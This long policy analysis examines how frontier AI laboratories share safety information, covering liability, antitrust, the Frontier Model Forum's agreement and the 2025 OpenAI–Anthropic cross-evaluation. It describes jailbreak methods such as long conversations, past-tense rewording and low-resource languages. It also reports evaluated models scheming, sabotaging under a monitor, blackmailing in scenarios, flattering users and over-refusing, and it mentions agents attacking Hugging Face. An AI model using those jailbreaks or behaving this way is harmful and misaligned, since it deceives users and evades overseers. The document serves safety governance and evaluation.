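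Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, returned to the assumption that disclosure hurts a company more than the added customer trust helps it. They extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of companies and to repeated play. Companies that care enough about the future can keep sharing even though nobody can fully verify a rival's report. The companies need either a body that rates the quality of each member's reports accurately enough to be informative, or a channel through which members tell each other whom they suspect of holding back.

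In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's examples, each company gains a fixed amount from every other company that shares. If six laboratories share and each message is worth 1 to each of its five recipients, every laboratory receives 5 per round. The earlier figures therefore also apply to a forum of six, if all the laboratories stop sharing when they catch one withholding. In another example, the reports overlap, so each additional one adds less. Full sharing may then not be best even for the group, because a sixth account of the same jailbreak can take more effort to write than it is worth.

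The disagreement comes mostly from the models' different assumptions. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn let companies cut their own spending when a partner shares, so free-riding appears. Naghizadeh and Liu hold that spending fixed, so companies choose only whether to share and this kind of free-riding can't occur. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that customers reward a company for sharing, which can outweigh the harm from leaks, while Naghizadeh and Liu assume that the reward is too small. The two earlier models also treat sharing as a single decision, so a company that withholds information can't be penalized by losing access to future information.

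It is unclear how much customers would reward AI laboratories for sharing information. Customers can see that a laboratory has joined a forum, but not whether it shares anything there, so a laboratory can get most of the goodwill by joining and staying quiet. A convener could reduce this incentive by publishing how many usable messages each member sent, if the members agreed.

Naghizadeh and Liu also cite studies that found that companies lost market value after publicly announcing security breaches. A laboratory in a forum tells only a few competitors, in confidence, so those losses suggest what it might lose if the information leaked. To estimate its expected loss from leaks, the laboratory has to multiply that figure by the probability of a leak.

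### Lawsuits and lost privilege

The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm involving AI. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018, hoping that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he attributes much of the companies' reluctance to liability.

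McGregor defines an "incident" as an event that causes harm, which is narrower than defining it as a system acting outside its authorised limits. A person must also prove harm to win damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, from which product liability law developed. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A candid engineering account of what went wrong, and why, could therefore help people suing the company that wrote it.

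The legal risk has grown. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, while about two thousand other lawsuits awaited the outcome. He also cites a settlement by Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI.

A forum's messages carry the same risk. The laboratory that reported 31 successful jailbreaks in 50 attempts has created a dated record that it knew about the weakness. Each of the five recipients now has a record of being warned, which would look bad if it did nothing and someone was later harmed. Some lawyers may therefore prefer that their engineers not receive such messages. A recipient can probably best protect itself by running the test promptly and recording what it did about the result.

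Companies do keep records that serve some of the same purposes, such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" and considers them underdeveloped in policy. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents, for which they have established methods and face less political resistance. His explanation is based on long experience and many conversations rather than a survey, and companies take a larger risk by reporting to a public database than by sharing information in a confidential forum. But confidentiality among forum members does not by itself prevent a court from ordering disclosure.

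Incidents handled through lawyers can also be harder to share. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court when their purpose is legal advice. *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, a law-firm note on Mondaq, recommends rehearsing a cyber incident under outside counsel's direction, partly to protect this privilege. Under US law, a company generally gives up the privilege if it voluntarily shows the communication to an outsider. Some exceptions cover parties with a common legal interest, but rivals who share only an interest in safer products can't count on them.

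Attorney-client privilege protects a laboratory's communications with its lawyer but not the underlying facts, so the laboratory can prepare two documents. The lawyer's memorandum on who might sue stays inside the company. The message to the forum gives the technical facts without opinions about fault, which is all other laboratories need to repair their filters. That message may still have to be produced in a lawsuit, but the laboratory avoids handing over the legal advice with it.

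### Competition law

Rivals who meet regularly also have to worry about the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They could once consult guidelines on collaboration that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice issued in 2000, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies thought the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis.

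In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, with comments due by 24 April. They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked competition experts what the new version should cover. The agencies appear to have issued no replacement by late November. Losing the old guidelines may matter less to AI laboratories than to smaller companies, because their safety zone covered only collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market (Mondaq, *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*). Six leading AI laboratories together would almost certainly have exceeded that limit.

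A forum can draw on the policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information that the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a model for AI safety. The agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise competition concerns. Sharing attack signatures and defensive measures is safer than sharing prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. The separate US statute that protects companies sharing cyber threat indicators has been extended only until 11 December 2026, although MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a longer renewal is pending.

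A jailbreak is similar enough to a software vulnerability that the comparison with cybersecurity is helpful. Comparing evaluations is riskier than sharing jailbreaks, because results for an unreleased model can reveal its capabilities and roughly when it will be ready. The safeguards lead can tell her counterparts that a filter fails after 40 exchanges, but she should not tell them that her company will delay its next model until the filter works, and she certainly should not ask them to delay theirs. Laboratories can more easily defend agreeing on when to publish a jailbreak than on when to release models.

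That distinction became important in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of its most capable systems. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that on 18 September, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of unlawfully agreeing to slow down. Although the complaint concerns the pace of development and not the exchange of safety findings, it gives lawyers a reason to review messages between these companies more carefully.

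Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Officials have been unenthusiastic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the combination to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

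Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them about coordinated slowdowns, which are harder to justify than sharing test results. One expert warned that the Supreme Court may have ruled out using safety benefits to excuse harm to competition. If that is correct, a forum has to avoid restricting competition, even when its purpose is safety.

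Before carrying out a plan, laboratories can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge the plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) notes that the department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026 and on 5 August withdrew one issued in 1987. That letter had lasted 39 years, which would be long enough for most forums. A larger weakness than the risk of withdrawal is that agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities, although courts may find it persuasive.

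Sharing jailbreaks and defences seems to carry a modest risk under competition law, and much of the burden is the time lawyers spend confirming this. The convener can reduce that time by checking a set of competition rules with the agencies and adding them to the forum's shared confidentiality terms.

### When one accident harms everybody

Laboratories also have a selfish reason to share information. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) warned in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that developers' failure to earn trust could lead to a general loss of trust in AI. After an accident at one laboratory, the others could then lose customers and face stricter regulation. Something similar happened after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei, whose own company had not caused the incident, cited it as a reason for the entire industry to slow down (Holland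 & Knight, *AI Pacing Agreements*).

The game can include this effect. Let d be the harm a laboratory expects to avoid by helping its rival prevent an accident. If a warning lowers the chance of an accident by one in a thousand, and the accident would do the sender 1,000 units of harm, then d is 1. The net loss from sharing falls from c to c − d, or from 2 to 1 in the example, and the share of withheld incidents the others must notice falls from 7 per cent to about 3 per cent. If d exceeds c, a laboratory gains by sharing even in a single round with no threat.

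But d can also be negative. Naghizadeh and Liu note that a company may conceal a defence because an attack on its competitor would bring it customers. If d is −1, the net cost rises to 3 and the others must notice 17 per cent of withheld incidents. When a warning does protect the whole industry, laboratories that sent nothing benefit as much as the one that sent it. Avin and colleagues therefore describe incident sharing as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each is tempted to leave it to the rest.

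Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a neutral party remove the names from reports. This would reduce what a laboratory stands to lose by sharing, but it would also make it harder to notice who is holding back. A convener can avoid some of this conflict by learning the names, keeping them from the other members, and telling each laboratory privately how its contributions compare with theirs. With only six laboratories, members may still guess who sent a report.

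No one seems to have measured d or p for AI laboratories. The companies' reluctance to contribute to a public database suggests that private costs outweighed the common interest there, but it does not settle what they would do in a confidential forum with fewer recipients. Better evidence would include:

- What happens to other laboratories after one has a serious accident. If their sales and market values rise, customers are switching, and the incentive to withhold is stronger. If they fall together, the common interest is stronger.
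- How many incidents a laboratory had already shared before outsiders exposed them. If outsiders expose 20 incidents in a year and the forum had heard about only 2, members are holding back most of what they know, or failing to notice it themselves.
- Whether laboratories send warnings when they expect nothing in return, for example to a member that has never contributed. Frequent unrewarded warnings would suggest that d is large.
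- Whether sharing increases when legal risk falls, as it might if the Justice Department approved a forum's rules. A large increase would mean that lawyers, more than rivalry, had been keeping the messages back.

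## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement meant to avoid several of these obstacles. It gives six competitors a confidential channel and limits what they may send through it and what recipients may do with the information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the organisation in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

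Before anyone signed, the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed. Meanwhile, it ran easier trials using material that companies published themselves. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum's staff helped notify researchers at the other companies. The publishing companies took little legal risk because the material was public. The trials could therefore test whether a warning would reach the right researchers, but not whether a company would share information it didn't plan to publish.

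### What members may share, and how they may use it

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who the attackers are, how they work, or threat indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address).
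- Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples are helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

The agreement has no separate category for incidents. A laboratory whose agent deletes the wrong folder can share what happened if the event exposed a flaw in the model. If the cause was a confusing permissions screen, the lesson may fall outside the agreement, even though another laboratory with a similar screen would want to know. Ordinary evaluation scores also don't fit the agreement well unless they concern a vulnerability or a dangerous capability.

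Recipients may use what they learn in nine ways, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve the detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change its training methods for safety, for example by generating artificial examples that address a known gap |
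| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures to particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety benchmarks and red-team exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Advance research, including work that enables independent testing |
| Safety guidance | Inform its internal safety policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
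| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Almost any honest repair fits at least one row, so the list matters more for the uses it leaves out. It does not allow a sales team to tell customers that a rival's filter fails after 40 exchanges, or a product team to move a launch date because of what a rival's unreleased model can do. The limit on launch dates is hard to enforce, since nobody can unlearn a fact and a launch date can move for many reasons. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the people who receive the information from advising on launches. Keeping the exchange narrow and technical also makes it easier to defend under competition law.

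### Why the scope is narrow

The Frontier Model Forum limits the agreement to a short list of risks mainly so that it can bring together the teams that build the fixes and give them information they need. That information gives the teams a reason to keep taking part, and without them the channel would be of little use.

The monthly call of six laboratories could go wrong in this way. One laboratory's safeguards lead sits through three months of policy updates, then sends a deputy who can't run a test. The other laboratories notice that their technical questions go unanswered and send deputies too, and by the end of the year nobody on the call can repair a filter.

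The Forum's executive director gave similar advice to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) recommends that channels for frontier AI risks prioritize signal over volume, so that important warnings do not get lost among technical details.

This reasoning is plausible, but the Forum has published no attendance figures to support it. The same six companies were still members in June 2026, but this is weak evidence of participation because a company can remain a member for years without sending anything. The number of companies that sent at least one item each quarter would be a better measure.

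### Following one jailbreak through the channel

Suppose the laboratory that found the jailbreak in long conversations wants to warn the others through the Forum's channel. The Forum has described some of what would happen next, but it has not made public many of the details that determine whether the warning would be useful.

The jailbreak clearly qualifies as a vulnerability, so a member may submit it. An outside researcher who found the same jailbreak could not, because only member companies take part. She would have to persuade one of them to listen. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. The Forum has not said publicly which staff at a member company make submissions, or whether they fill in a template.

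The item must then be cleared before competitors can see it. The Forum describes a legal and technical infrastructure that protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with competition law. It does not say whether a lawyer reads each item, whether its own staff can read it, whether they remove the sender's name, or how long this takes. The check could take two hours or two weeks, and after two weeks the warning might be of little use.

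Recipients are meant to include the teams who build fixes. It is unclear whether every item goes to all six companies and whether each company has named a person to receive it. Once the safeguards lead at another laboratory has the message, the permitted uses allow her to run the script as an evaluation, change her output filter as a safeguard, and generate artificial long conversations to train a safer model. She would need to ask before showing the script to a contractor or a government institute.

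The public description includes no duty to tell the sender what happened and no penalty for misusing or withholding an item. If the safeguards lead finds that the fix fails on her model, the sender may never hear about it, and the Forum may not learn whether the warning was usable. The agreement itself may cover all of this. Keeping the storage arrangements secret is sensible, but publishing a blank template and a target response time would help hackers very little.

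### What the Forum has reported

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer and more secure. By May the Forum was making the stronger claim that the information had led to concrete improvements across member firms. It gave no example of an improvement either time.

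If a repository contains 500 jailbreaks in a standard format, each with a script, a laboratory can run them all against a new model overnight and see which ones work. A repository of 500 prompts copied from public websites would be nearly useless, because the other five laboratories probably have most of them already.

The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. For example, a question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. The resources cover cyber and biological risks and include evaluation datasets and documents on emerging practices for how models respond to such prompts. A shared dataset could make the laboratories' refusal rates easier to compare if they score partial answers the same way.

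All these results are the Forum's own statements about its own work. It has not published the number of items shared, how quickly members responded, or any independent assessment. A short annual statement could fill much of the gap. An invented one might read:

> Members shared 60 items this year. Of these, 35 contained something new to at least one recipient, and 14 led a recipient to change a model, test or safeguard. Half of those changes came within nine days of the warning.

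Those numbers would reveal nothing about any particular jailbreak or company. They would also be more informative than a count of items, which a member could raise by sending the others what they already know. An outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could choose ten items at random and ask the recipients what they did in response. Lawyers might still object that the record could create liability.

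The cost of the channel is also unknown. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and to evaluations, but that money did not pay for the channel. The channel mostly takes up members' staff time, and members have published no estimate of how much.

In November 2026 the Forum released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it resembles the CVSS, a standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, and applies to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Users of the scale give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

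- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools. A 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable at cyberattacks as one without safeguards.
- Capability scope is the range of attacks it helps with. A 0 means that it works for a single action or target and can't be adapted to others.
- Ease of deployment is how easily an attacker can put it to use.
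- Ease of discovery is how easily somebody else could find it.

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic might score 0 for capability gain, because attackers can already buy that service cheaply. Capability gain is measured against what ordinary tools can do, so a jailbreak that scores above 0 today could deserve a lower score in two years as those tools improve.

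A rating would have improved the message about long conversations by letting the safeguards leads who received it know whether to start work that night or on Monday. They would still have needed the script and the filter results to repair the problem. The scale is only a draft, and the Forum advises against relying on it before comments close on 21 December. A common scale would also spare companies from translating between several. Anthropic, for example, had already published its own draft severity scale, developed with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme.

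### Evidence of model copying

In April 2026, reports circulated that members were also using the Forum to share evidence of model copying through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which transfers much of the teacher's ability. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. Meserole calls it adversarial distillation when somebody does this to another company's model on an industrial scale and against that company's terms of service.

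The reports are hard to confirm. AutoKaam, an unsigned website, claims that the Forum expanded its charter that month so that members could share attempted extractions, their typical patterns and the attackers' tactics. But the site also gets the list of founding companies wrong, so it is a poor source on the charter. The Forum's May brief listed the same three categories as before and did not mention copying. Meserole's testimony in June supports the reports indirectly. He described distillation as a threat to cybersecurity, asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. This suggests that members wanted to exchange evidence of distillation, and possibly that they had started.

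Sharing evidence of distillation can fit a safety mandate. Distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and if the developer of the copy releases it openly, anyone can use it without filters. Harvesting a model's answers through thousands of fake accounts also resembles the unauthorised access that the agreement's second category covers. The agreement would permit a recipient to use the evidence to detect similar accounts.

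But copying also costs the members sales, so they would have a commercial reason to stop even a competitor whose copy had excellent safeguards, and the safety argument would then be much weaker. The exchange is easiest to defend if members share patterns of behaviour and each decides for itself which accounts to close, and much harder to defend if they agree to refuse a particular customer.

Model copying is also an easy subject for rivals to cooperate on, because the suspected copier is outside the group and every member gains from stopping it. Even if members share a lot of evidence of copying through the channel, that will not show that they are willing to report their own failures.

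### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are planning a separate AI standards body. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. He based the proposal partly on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for the industry to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

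The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, recounts. They then went ahead without government oversight. The fullest account of the plan outside The Information comes from a Chinese financial news site, where 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织,最早今年年底启动*, lists four functions. The Authority would:

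- support outside testing of models before their release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubted it had enough resources. The group had not decided on membership either, but it expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments. The standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

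Some people in the industry worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. 李 reports another doubt, from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum. In this person's view, such organisations do not necessarily solve the problems of governing AI, and companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern. This is one anonymous opinion, but the risk is familiar, because a body can be announced quickly while an exchange that changes models takes years to develop.

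The Authority overlaps with the Forum's channel more in membership than in function. It would mostly write rules and certify the people who check compliance. Its enforcement powers were still undefined in September, and if it gained the power to punish companies, they would be reluctant to tell it about near misses. The Authority could help the Forum by publishing a set of incident definitions, because the Forum's members might otherwise describe similar events in six different ways.

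The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have launched it.

### The SAFE exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes open tools for AI security, formed on 27 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed exchange that would take incident reports directly. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

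Under the draft, organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehaviour by agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across its members and publish recommendations based on the evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says these might include reusable tests and detection rules. It adds that governance would be independent under the draft, so that no single vendor could control the findings. Digital Magazin's *SAFE Working Group* notes that the Linux Foundation, which published the proposal, used NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system as an example.

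SAFE could fill a gap in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Many of the alliance's members deploy AI agents that run on other companies' models. Uber alone monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. If an agent repeatedly tries to open files it has no permission to read, a deployer may notice before the model's developer does, and the blocked attempts may never become public. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, expects reports of such near misses to be the most valuable. He also points out that an agent's misbehaviour often leaves no flaw to patch and no signature to search for, so the usual systems for disclosing software vulnerabilities are poorly suited to reporting it.

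The exchange's weakness is its membership, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance by 4 August. If the fault lies in one of their models, the alliance can notify the developer but can't count on getting the internal logs that explain what happened. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Frontier Model Forum and the alliance, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026), but they may not be able to relay the Forum's information to the alliance. None of the Forum's nine permitted uses clearly allows a company to pass a rival's jailbreak to more than 120 other organisations, though either company could send its own findings to both groups.

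SAFE was still a draft in August. The alliance does not appear to have announced since then that it is accepting reports.

### Whether another body is worth its cost

Four Forum members, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were among the six companies that signed an accord on AI safety at the White House in September. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and outside audits, and to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI signed an international declaration in which companies promise early warnings and common technical standards, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US government also plans an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI.

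If the Standards Authority launches, Anthropic and OpenAI will each have at least four overlapping commitments. If all four require a monthly meeting like the one described earlier, which took 48 hours a year from each attendee, a safeguards lead who attends them all would spend 192 hours a year on them, or nearly five working weeks. Some of these bodies will meet less often, and laboratories can send different staff, but few people can explain why a filter failed.

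The timing is also poor, because staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may have to launch the Authority in the same weeks as they meet other deadlines. After meeting the signatories in early December, the White House announced that each would form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The signatories also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

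A new confidential channel would also have to repeat the set-up work, which took the Frontier Model Forum a year. As a guess at the staffing, suppose each of the six members assigned one lawyer and one technical expert for one eight-hour day a week over 48 weeks. The total would be 6 × 2 × 8 × 48 = 4,608 hours. If each message saved 200 hours, as in the earlier example, the channel would need about 23 messages as good as the detailed jailbreak warning to recover that time.

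Meserole similarly urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His argument is still persuasive for exchanges among the six companies, which have already negotiated their legal terms. Adding a category for incidents and near misses to the agreement would probably take less work than persuading the same lawyers to approve a second agreement.

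The argument is weaker for people the Forum's channel leaves out. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Deployers and independent researchers would have to wait longer. SAFE could serve them sooner, as long as the large developers at least agree to receive its warnings. Each developer could do this without joining the alliance by naming an engineer to take the calls.

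The Forum and SAFE could also use the same report form, so that Microsoft, for example, would need to write up each of its own incidents only once. The Forum has said it wants its practices to work with other channels where appropriate. The Standards Authority could define the terms on the form and leave the confidential exchange to others.

The six companies can check how well their current channel works before committing staff to another body. Each has records of what it received and what it changed as a result. If most items led to nothing, the companies should find out why before they build another channel, since the same lawyers and engineers would run it.

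## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

The Frontier Model Forum keeps its members' exchanges confidential, but two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published the results of a joint evaluation. In June and early July 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both released their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

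Each company tested models that the other already sold through its API, which lets outside developers' software use a model. Neither tested ChatGPT or the Claude app, which may add instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models, because a filter might have blocked a dangerous request before the testers could see how the model responded to it. The companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison, and showed each other the results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings.

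Anthropic's models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Testers can switch this reasoning on or off in the Claude models.

| Tester | Family of tests | What happened in them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Instruction hierarchy | Simulated users tried to make a model break its developer's instructions, for example by revealing a password |
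| OpenAI | Jailbreaking | The model received 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each. In another test, students tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away answers |
| OpenAI | Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | The model answered factual questions without access to the web |
| OpenAI | Scheming | The model did 13 simulated jobs, 100 times each, in which it could break a rule and lie about it |
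| Anthropic | Automated auditing | A version of Claude played users in thousands of long conversations, and another Claude model scored the results |
| Anthropic | Agentic misalignment | Fictional scenarios gave the model a reason to do harm, such as blackmailing someone |
| Anthropic | Sabotage | The model did an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model watched |
| Anthropic | Open-ended investigation | An AI investigator searched for harmful behaviour without a list of scenarios, 50 times per model |

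### What the tests found

Both companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are now only of historical interest. Bowman and colleagues found that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, though every model behaved worryingly in some simulations. The o3 model matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most of Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 advised moving 55 per cent of a cautious 68-year-old widow's savings into shares, including risky leveraged funds, to increase her financial adviser's fees. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing too readily with users.

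In OpenAI's tests, both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly at protecting a password. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall, and Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* gives average rates below 25 per cent for all the models.

The two companies' models differed sharply in how often they refused to answer factual questions. Claude refused as many as 70 per cent of them. On history, both Claude models refused about a third of the questions. On music and entertainment, Opus 4 refused 62 per cent and Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent. When they answered, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. In one of the two tests, OpenAI's models nearly always answered, so they gave more right answers but also many more wrong ones. The ratio of right to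 wrong answers in that test was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

Whether a model should answer cautiously or eagerly depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. Out of 100 questions, the cautious model answers 30 and gets 15 right, while the eager model answers 90 and gets 45 right. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts k, the cautious model scores 15(1 − k) and the eager model scores 45(1 − k). The eager model scores higher if k is below 1 and lower if k is above 1. A wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz, but it could kill a patient if a nurse is checking a dose. A hallucination rate alone would have favoured Claude, and a count of right answers would have favoured o3. OpenAI discussed refusals, right answers and wrong answers separately, so readers can apply their own k.

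Anthropic's tests seemed to show the opposite pattern, with o3 refusing too readily in about 4 per cent of conversations, the highest rate of any model, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. But o3 refused these fairly harmless requests on safety grounds, often in cybersecurity, whereas Claude had mostly declined because it was unsure of a fact. A forum that compares refusal rates has to count the two kinds of refusal separately.

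### Flaws in the tests

A bad score can come from a weakness in the model or a fault in the test, and the testers have to work out which. A laboratory can respond to a weakness by changing the model's training or filters, but if the test is at fault, those changes may make the model worse.

Claude scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI's jailbreak tests. When OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide his discrimination against certain tenants. The grader correctly passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained the fair housing rules. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

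One weakness remained after this review. Claude was more likely than o3 to answer a forbidden question if the user rewrote it in the past tense, as though asking about history. OpenAI's account of this weakness comes close to the standard for usable output. It named the affected models and included an example, so a safeguards lead at Anthropic could rewrite a few hundred forbidden questions in the past tense and test the models on them the same afternoon, though she would still have to find the fix herself.

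A good score can also mislead. Claude sometimes resisted jailbreaks in languages with little training data, such as Guarani, apparently because it didn't understand the request. A later model that understands Guarani better might comply with it.

Anthropic's tests had a different problem, because their format suited its own models. A model uses a tool by writing a command in a set format. Anthropic's auditing tests used a plain-text format designed for Claude instead of the one OpenAI's models normally use. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations, often by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues blamed the format for these errors and thought it complicated the results of the deception and self-preservation tests, which relied heavily on tools, but had little effect on the misuse and sycophancy results. Claude succeeded more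 often than OpenAI's models in the sabotage tests, but much of that gap may also have come from Anthropic's software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

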